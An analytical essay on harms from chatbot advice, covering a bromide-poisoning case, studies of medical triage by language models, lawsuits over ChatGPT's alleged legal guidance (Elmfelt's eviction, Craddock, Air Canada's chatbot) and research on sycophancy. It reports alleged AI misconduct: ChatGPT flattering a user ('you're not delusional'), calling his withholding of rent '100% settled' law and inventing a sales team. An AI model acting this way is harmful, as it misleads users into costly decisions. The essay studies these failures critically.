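*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. He became paranoid and began to hallucinate. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per liter, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

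The man had read that table salt, sodium chloride, was bad for him and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his salt with sodium bromide he bought online, and used it for three months. Bromide poisoning was common a century ago, when doctors prescribed bromide as a sedative. The man spent three weeks in the hospital and recovered.

This case report can establish that the man had bromide poisoning, because a laboratory measured the bromide and he got better after he stopped taking it. It also shows doctors a danger they might otherwise miss. It can't show how often ChatGPT leads people to poison themselves, or whether this man, who was already experimenting with his diet, would have found sodium bromide without it.

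His doctors didn't have his chat history either. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and noted that context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. They suspected that he had read about replacing chloride with bromide for another purpose, such as cleaning. If so, the chatbot's statement may have been true, and the chatbot's failure was that it didn't find out he meant to eat the bromide.

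In Winters's case, by contrast, many of his messages survive, but the medical cause is open to dispute. The best individual case would have both a complete chat log and an unambiguous diagnosis, but it would still be evidence about only one person.

### How a user can go wrong when the model knows the answer

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), by Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues, reports the most informative trial, which was led from Oxford. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden terrible headache. The researchers gave them to 1,298 people in Britain, who had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual source, often a search engine or the health service's website.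 They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | About 47% | No significant difference from people using a model |

The models clearly had medical knowledge that didn't reach the people using them. One reason was that users often left out important symptoms. A doctor would have asked about them, but the models usually answered using only what they were given. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people described much the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

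More information was lost when users chose their final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, but users named one in only about a third of their answers. So even when a model had mentioned a relevant condition, users failed to choose it about half the time. For example, a model might list gallstones, indigestion and a stomach ulcer, and a user who has just eaten a greasy dinner might pick indigestion because she lacks the medical knowledge to choose well.

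The participants were acting out a written scenario, and someone in real pain might describe the pain better or take the answer more seriously. The models are also very old by the standards of late 2026. But the study is still a good reason not to judge a chatbot by its exam results.

It doesn't explain what happened to Winters, who had told ChatGPT a great deal about himself. If the complaint is right, he mostly followed ChatGPT's advice, and the advice was wrong.

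### Tests of ChatGPT Health and newer models

In *ChatGPT Health Performance in a Structured Test of Triage Recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested the product's advice on triage, or how urgently someone needs care. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers presented each under 16 conditions, varying details such as the patient's race or whether a relative had played down the symptoms, for a total of 960 responses. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was too slow in 52% of the emergencies. It recognized a typical stroke and a severe allergic reaction, but it told some patients whose breathing was failing, or who had diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acids in the blood), to see a doctor within a day or two.

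The 960 responses are variations on the same 60 cases, so a few hard cases can greatly affect the percentage. Winters's complaint also overstates the results by claiming that the more acute a medical crisis was, the less reliably the system recommended an emergency room. The researchers did find misplaced warnings, but those were the alerts for suicidal users, which appeared more often for people who named no method than for those who did.

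A stronger criticism is that the researchers made the system choose one of four lettered answers and told it not to ask questions. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure in the assessment of consumer health AI* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) tested five newer general models on 17 scenarios, both in that format and as ordinary messages from a patient. Ordinary messages raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points overall, and from 48% to 80% for a severe asthma attack. Some models recommended emergency care in their own words but picked a less urgent answer when they had to choose a letter.

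That is encouraging, because patients don't ask for lettered answers. But the average improvement was modest, and the team didn't test ChatGPT Health itself. The simulated patients also included the relevant details in their messages, while many of Bean's real participants left them out.

The complaint says that in August 2025 a newer model scored below 70% on "realistic" conversations. That result is more favorable to OpenAI than the complaint implies. The score appears to come from *HealthBench* (Arora and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's own test of 5,000 health conversations, which 262 doctors helped to design. It is the share of points a model earns for things such as asking about a missing symptom or recommending urgent care, so a score of 67% doesn't mean that a third of the answers were dangerous. GPT-4o had scored 32%, so the newer models were evidently much better than the one Winters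 used, at least on OpenAI's own test.

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu and colleagues, 2025) tested AMIE, a Google AI system that questions patients. Trained actors played patients in 159 scenarios and consulted by text with either AMIE or one of 20 primary care doctors. AMIE diagnosed them more accurately than the doctors did, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. The doctors weren't used to working by text, and trained actors are easier to question than frightened patients. Still, a system that takes a proper history could recover some of the information Bean's participants left out.

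All these studies involve short conversations, while the lawsuits describe relationships lasting months. A model could pass all of these tests and still grow more agreeable by the five-hundredth message, or be slow to revise a diagnosis it made three weeks earlier. To test for that, researchers would need simulated patients who keep coming back, worsen slowly and want to hear that they can stay at home.

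### People with no doctor to ask

The best argument for medical advice from chatbots is that many people can't get it anywhere else. The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated in 2023 that about 4.5 billion people lacked full coverage of essential health services. Someone caring for a feverish child at night, six hours from a clinic, can ask ChatGPT or a neighbor, use a search engine, or wait until morning. An adviser that is right most of the time could help that person a great deal, even if a good doctor would be right more often.

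This argument doesn't apply to Winters or the engineer in Seattle. Winters had a wife who was a registered nurse and a hospital that could treat him, and the engineer had doctors from whom she allegedly hid her plan. In both cases ChatGPT replaced care that was available. Winters started asking ChatGPT about his health after years of feeling dismissed by doctors, and it answered at any hour and never seemed impatient. Those qualities make a chatbot useful to people without a doctor, but they can also make it more appealing than a doctor to people who have one.

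Wrong advice is also most dangerous for people without doctors, because nobody is likely to catch the mistake. If a chatbot tells the mother that the fever can wait, she may have no nurse in the family to disagree.

Winters wants a court to make ChatGPT refuse all questions about diagnosis and treatment, in a way users can't get around. That would prevent some disasters, but it would also stop ChatGPT from telling someone with no other source of advice how to recognize dehydration. He also wants conversations to end automatically when someone needs immediate medical help. That is closer to the right idea, but a chatbot that stops responding to a man on his bathroom floor may frighten him more than it helps. It would be better for ChatGPT to keep telling him to call an ambulance instead of explaining how to get back to his chair. OpenAI could make that change and still let ChatGPT answer other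 medical questions.

AI could also assist the clinician instead of advising the patient directly. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) examined 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool that used an OpenAI model to check their notes and warn them of possible mistakes. Those clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. Patients' own reports of recovery did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI helped run the study. The approach seems promising, but patients still need a clinic they can reach.

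### The missing comparison

Lawsuits can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good. Four suits among hundreds of millions of weekly users provide almost no information about the rate of injury, since most people who are hurt never sue and many never learn why they got worse. Lawsuits also leave out people who went to the hospital in time because ChatGPT told them to.

A useful study would compare people who have a medical chatbot with similar people who rely on their usual sources of advice. It would follow both groups for months and count missed emergencies, delays in treatment, bad drug reactions, unnecessary visits and deaths. It should report the results separately for people with and without a regular doctor, because a chatbot could help one group and harm the other.

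Such a trial would have to be very large. If 1 person in 10,000 suffers a serious delay in care each year and a chatbot doubles that risk, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also be hard to keep the comparison group from using chatbots, which are available free on phones.

OpenAI is better placed than any university to answer this question. It could randomly give some consenting users a version of ChatGPT that more readily tells people to see a doctor, then compare their later medical records with those of consenting users who have the ordinary version. This would show whether a more cautious ChatGPT gets people like Winters to the hospital sooner, and how many others it sends there unnecessarily. It wouldn't show whether the world is better off with ChatGPT than without it.

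## Automated advice on money, housing and personal disputes

Klaus Elmfelt, a 60-year-old Dane, alleges that he lost his home because ChatGPT told him he could stop paying rent. He sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 2, 2026. Elmfelt knew he was using software, as did Scott Winters, the pastor who asked ChatGPT about his dizzy spells. No court has decided whether OpenAI must pay for advice like this, but in 2024 a small Canadian tribunal made an airline pay for a false statement by its chatbot.

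### The advice to withhold rent

The dispute began in March 2025, when Elmfelt's landlord told him to give up one of his two dogs. Elmfelt also believed the property company owed him money. According to Tech Times UK's *60-Year-Old Man Sues OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Cost Him His Home* (2026), he alleges that ChatGPT told him Danish law let him stop paying rent and stay in the apartment. "You will not end up on the street. Legally impossible," it allegedly wrote, citing "100% settled Danish tenancy law". It also drafted a letter to notify the landlord that he would stop paying.

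Elmfelt withheld the rent for three months. The landlord began legal proceedings, and the authorities evicted him in June 2026. He slept outdoors behind a rented car with both dogs for several weeks, and now lives in a cabin at a campsite.

If ChatGPT gave this advice, it was badly wrong. Under Denmark's Rent Act, a landlord can generally end a lease if the tenant still hasn't paid 14 days after a formal demand. Even a tenant whose landlord owes him money takes a serious risk by withholding rent, because a court may disagree about the debt. Elmfelt could have kept paying rent and claimed the money separately.

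The man and ChatGPT discussed more than his rent. *Danish man is suing OpenAI, blaming ChatGPT for his eviction* (Thorsen, 2026) reports that his lawyers count more than 41,000 messages and at least 641 hours of conversation. Tech Times UK puts the period at eight months, which works out to more than two and a half hours a day, at about a message a minute. ChatGPT allegedly persuaded him that they were developing AI products worth billions of dollars and that a sales team inside ChatGPT was negotiating deals for him. During the eviction proceedings, it drew up budgets for homes in New York and a villa in Tuscany. It allegedly told him, "You're not delusional — you're just ahead of the curve," when he began to have doubts.

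These fantasies make it harder to say why he stopped paying rent. The talk of billions could have made him more willing to risk losing his apartment if he expected to buy a villa. OpenAI could answer that he was already angry about the dog and the money, and would have withheld the rent anyway. His case is much stronger if ChatGPT suggested withholding rent before he mentioned it than if he had already decided to and only wanted help with the letter.

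OpenAI replied that its safeguards are designed to recognize distress and direct people to real-world help, and that it keeps improving them with clinical input (Thorsen takes this reply from the Daily Mail). This may be relevant to the imaginary sales team, but it doesn't address the complaint about the rent. A tenant can calmly ask whether he has to pay, and a safeguard designed to detect distress would not catch a wrong answer.

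### Whether he was deceived

Elmfelt's complaint comes close to alleging impersonation. In a passage quoted by the Greek newspaper To Pontiki in *Έπος: Δανός μηνύει το ChatGPT* (2026), his lawyers say that ChatGPT presented itself as his adviser, business partner, legal representative, confidant and, above all, friend, rather than as software. But in the messages that To Pontiki and Tech Times UK quote, ChatGPT never calls itself a lawyer.

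The description could still matter. California courts usually treat predictions and opinions, including opinions about the law, as too uncertain to be misrepresentations, unless the speaker claims special knowledge that the listener lacks. A chatbot that acts as a man's legal adviser and calls the law "100% settled" arguably claims such knowledge, even if he knows it is a chatbot. The table applies this rule to the alleged statements.

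| What ChatGPT allegedly told him | Kind of statement | As a misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|
| He would not end up on the street | Prediction | Weak, unless it claimed special knowledge |
| Danish tenancy law was settled in his favor | Opinion about the law | Arguable, for the same reason |
| A sales team was negotiating deals for him | Present fact | Clearly false, but he must show what believing it cost him |
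| He was not delusional | Reassurance | Weak |

The sales team is the closest parallel here to the invented people in earlier cases. Elmfelt knew what ChatGPT was, but he could have believed that it had colleagues. OpenAI also could not defend the claim about the team as a reasonable view of a difficult question, because the team did not exist.

### A refund from Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto. Air Canada offered reduced fares to bereaved passengers, and its website chatbot replied that a passenger who had already traveled could claim the reduction "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". Moffatt bought full-price tickets, about C$1,640 for both directions, and applied for the reduction within days. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. An employee later admitted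 that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the airline offered a C$200 coupon.

Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, mostly online and without lawyers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation and worked through the elements:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was a business dealing with its customer.
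2. The chatbot's statement about refunds was untrue.
3. Air Canada had been careless, because it had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that the chatbot was accurate.
4. Moffatt relied on the statement, and it was reasonable to do so.
5. Moffatt lost money by paying more than the bereavement fare.

Air Canada had two main defenses. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers understood this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the company was responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its site more than another, or check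 one against the other.

The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, which interest and fees raised to C$812.02.

The claim was for negligence, not fraud, so Moffatt did not have to show that anyone at Air Canada knew the chatbot was wrong or wanted it to mislead customers. For the same reason, negligence fits most chatbot mistakes better than fraud does, including those of modern language models, whose makers can't read every answer in advance.

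The decision does not bind any court. Lawyers cite it often, but no court appears to have applied it to the maker of a general chatbot. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a better-known American ruling, a Georgia judge rejected a radio host's defamation claim over ChatGPT's false statement to a journalist that someone had accused the host of embezzlement. The judge relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes. But the journalist soon worked out that the story was false, and defamation has its own rules, so the ruling is little guide to how a court would treat a user who believed a chatbot's answer and acted on it.

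Elmfelt's case differs from Moffatt's in ways that help OpenAI. Air Canada was describing its own refund policy, which it knew and could have included in the chatbot's answers. OpenAI does not write Danish law and has no part in Elmfelt's lease. It also warns users to check important information, whereas Air Canada's customers had gone to the most obvious place to check. Elmfelt can answer that OpenAI sold or gave him a product that responds to legal questions in any country, and that it could have trained the product to give less certain answers. On that argument, the more confidently a system's answer rules out eviction, the less a general warning about mistakes should count.

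### Contracts, lawyers and a successful tenant

A federal case may test negligent misrepresentation sooner. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) describes *Craddock v. OpenAI*, filed on July 7 by the owner of a bridal design business. She paid for a premium ChatGPT subscription in 2025 and sent manufacturers confidentiality agreements that ChatGPT had drafted. She says the agreements were incomplete and inconsistent, and left her designs less protected than she thought.

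She alleges negligent and intentional misrepresentation, and blames OpenAI both for what ChatGPT wrote and for presenting it as a capable business assistant. Including the second claim is sensible because people at OpenAI decided how to describe the product, so she can argue that claim without arguing about what a model knows.

Her other evidence comes from a night in July 2025, when she questioned ChatGPT from midnight until 5 a.m. about whether it was truthful, then asked it to sign contracts promising to tell the truth and keep her information confidential. It supplied what it called a binding electronic signature under a federal law of 2000, and she wants the court to hold OpenAI to the agreement. That law lets software form contracts, but only if the software's action is legally attributable to the party it would bind. An online shop's checkout page passes this test because the shop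 set it up to take orders. OpenAI did not set up ChatGPT to sign agreements on the company's behalf, so this claim will probably fail.

The signature may also damage her other claims. She had doubted ChatGPT's honesty for five hours and then accepted its assurance that it would be honest, which a court may not consider reasonable. The losses that Daily Journal describes are mostly risk and delay, which are harder to quantify than Moffatt's fare.

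Robin Feldman, a law professor in San Francisco, told Daily Journal that the core question in such suits is whether AI models are "more like libraries with information or more like active advisors". ChatGPT can be either, depending on the request. A user who asks about the Danish law on unpaid rent is using it much like a library. If ChatGPT then tells him that he can't lose his home and writes the letter to his landlord, it is acting as an adviser, and comparing it to a library does little to help OpenAI.

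Bad legal advice can also harm somebody who never used the chatbot. An insurer has sued OpenAI over an Illinois disability dispute that the insurer thought it had settled. It alleges that ChatGPT persuaded the claimant, Graciela Dela Torre, to fire her lawyer and reopen the dispute with filings that cited invented cases, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Posed as a Lawyer, Convinced an Illinois Woman to Fire Hers*. "Posed" may be too strong, because persuading a client to fire her lawyer is not the same as claiming to be one. The insurer wants OpenAI to cover its costs, but it can't bring an ordinary misrepresentation claim because it did not believe or rely on anything ChatGPT told Dela Torre.

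AI can also help people who can't afford a lawyer. *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how David, a south London tenant, challenged a rent increase of £17.92 a month on his one-bedroom apartment. He looked up the rents of similar properties himself, then used AI to draft his case and check his work. An independent tribunal found that he was already paying too much and cut his rent by about $279 a month.

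David was probably lucky in some respects, and one success is no better evidence than one eviction. But he used the AI more safely than Elmfelt allegedly did. A tribunal examined his argument before anything depended on it, and if he had lost, he would have owed about $24 more a month. Elmfelt acted on the advice first, and could lose his home if it was wrong. A chatbot could take account of that difference by helping freely with a form that someone else will review, but insisting on a second opinion before a tenant stops paying rent.

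### Questions about money

The British consumer group Which? tested six AI tools in 2025 with 40 questions on money, law, health, travel and consumer rights. Its experts scored the answers for qualities such as accuracy, clarity and usefulness. Perplexity came first with 71%, ChatGPT scored 64%, and Meta AI came last with 55%. An accurate answer could lose points for being unclear, so a score of 71% does not mean that 71% of the answers were right.

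Which? asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance in an ISA, a British account with tax-free returns, deliberately overstating the £20,000 limit. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot gave advice without pointing out the error. Some tools directed people who wanted a tax refund to companies that charge for the work, alongside the government's free service. Google's Gemini advised a customer to withhold money from a builder who had done a bad job. Which? warned that this could put the customer in breach of contract.

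The ISA mistake attracted the most attention but might cost very little. If someone managed to put in £5,000 too much and earned 4% on it, they would make £200 in a year and owe £40 in tax at 20%. A company that kept 40% of a £500 tax refund would cost her £200. The advice about the builder could cost the most, because a dispute over a new kitchen can involve thousands of pounds and end in court. It is also much the same mistake that ChatGPT allegedly made with Elmfelt, telling someone with a genuine grievance to stop paying before anyone had decided who was right.

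Forty questions, only some of them about money, are too few to establish an error rate for financial advice, and the companies have since replaced the models. The test is more useful as a list of mistakes to check for in newer models, such as accepting a false figure in the user's question.

There appear to be few documented cases of people losing money because a general chatbot recommended a real investment. The large, well-documented losses come from scams, such as advertisements that used false endorsements from well-known financial figures. The small number of cases doesn't show that chatbots give good investment advice, because sensible investments lose money too, which makes a loss hard to blame on anyone. Suppose ChatGPT tells Omar to put £10,000 in a fund of technology shares, and his investment falls to £7,000. The fall doesn't show that the advice was bad. But if he had told ChatGPT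 that he needed the money for a house in three months, the advice would have been bad even if the fund had risen.

Omar would also have fewer ways to get his money back than the client of a human adviser. In Britain, clients can take complaints about an authorized financial adviser to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and a compensation scheme may pay if the firm has failed. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates advisers, says neither covers advice from general-purpose AI tools. A user comparing a free chatbot with a paid adviser may not realize that part of the adviser's fee pays for this protection.

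### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

The alleged reassurance that Elmfelt was merely ahead of the curve is an extreme example of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with users. Myra Cheng and colleagues studied a more ordinary form in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They found that 11 models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. They also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all from posters whom other users had judged to be at fault. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

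The researchers then tested how such answers affect people in two experiments with 1,604 participants. In the first, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the forum and read an AI response that either approved of their behavior or questioned it. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to do one or the other. Participants then rated how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing or changing their behavior.

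| Compared with an AI that questioned them | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |

A later version, published in *Science* in 2026, added a third experiment and brought the total to 2,405 people, with similar conclusions.

The smaller figures are more relevant because people know far more about their own quarrels than about a stranger's. A 10% drop after a single conversation is modest, but people who take every argument to a chatbot would experience it repeatedly. The study measured intentions, and nobody checked who apologized. Part of the gap may also come from the other chatbot, which could have made people more willing to apologize than no advice would have. In the real conflicts, the researchers heard only one side, so some of the people who felt they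 were in the right presumably were in the right.

Participants trusted the flattering AI more and were more eager to use it again. They also considered it about as objective as the one that questioned them. The last result is the most worrying, because people can correct for flattery only if they notice it.

The researchers also tried giving the same verdict in a more neutral tone, and it made no difference. So a company could make its chatbot sound less like a friend and still leave users just as sure that they were right. To make them less sure, it would have to change what the chatbot tells them about their behavior.

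### Whether flattery misrepresents anything

Suppose Nora tells her brother she is ill, skips his birthday dinner and goes to a concert. He finds out, and she asks a chatbot whether she owes him an apology. The chatbot answers that she was protecting her own needs and that he is overreacting. This is bad advice, but it is hard to call it a misrepresentation, because Nora knows she is talking to software, the chatbot has stated no false facts, and people can disagree about how much a birthday dinner matters.

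A human friend might have given Nora the same answer, but she knows that her friend is fond of her and dislikes her brother, so she can discount it. She has no such reason to discount the chatbot's answer, because it has never met either of them and seems to have nothing at stake. If she takes its answer as the view of a neutral outsider, she is mistaken about something that affects her decision. Its approval is much weaker evidence that she behaved well if it would also have approved of her brother's behavior had he asked.

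That mistake resembles the deceptions in earlier cases, although nobody has lied about who is speaking. Whether the company is responsible for it depends on what else Nora has been told. If she asks, "Would you tell me if I was wrong?" and the chatbot says it would, that is a claim about its behavior that a test like the one by Cheng and colleagues could show to be false. A company that advertises its chatbot as impartial makes the same claim to everyone. If its own tests showed that the chatbot usually sides with the user, the Federal Trade Commission could reasonably ask whether the advertisement was deceptive.

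Nora would have little to sue over. She may have lost some of her brother's trust, but a court would struggle to value that loss in money or to establish that she would otherwise have apologized. Her brother has an even weaker claim, because the chatbot never told him anything. A better remedy would be for the chatbot to ask Nora how her brother would describe the evening before it gave an opinion, and to say that it had heard only her account.
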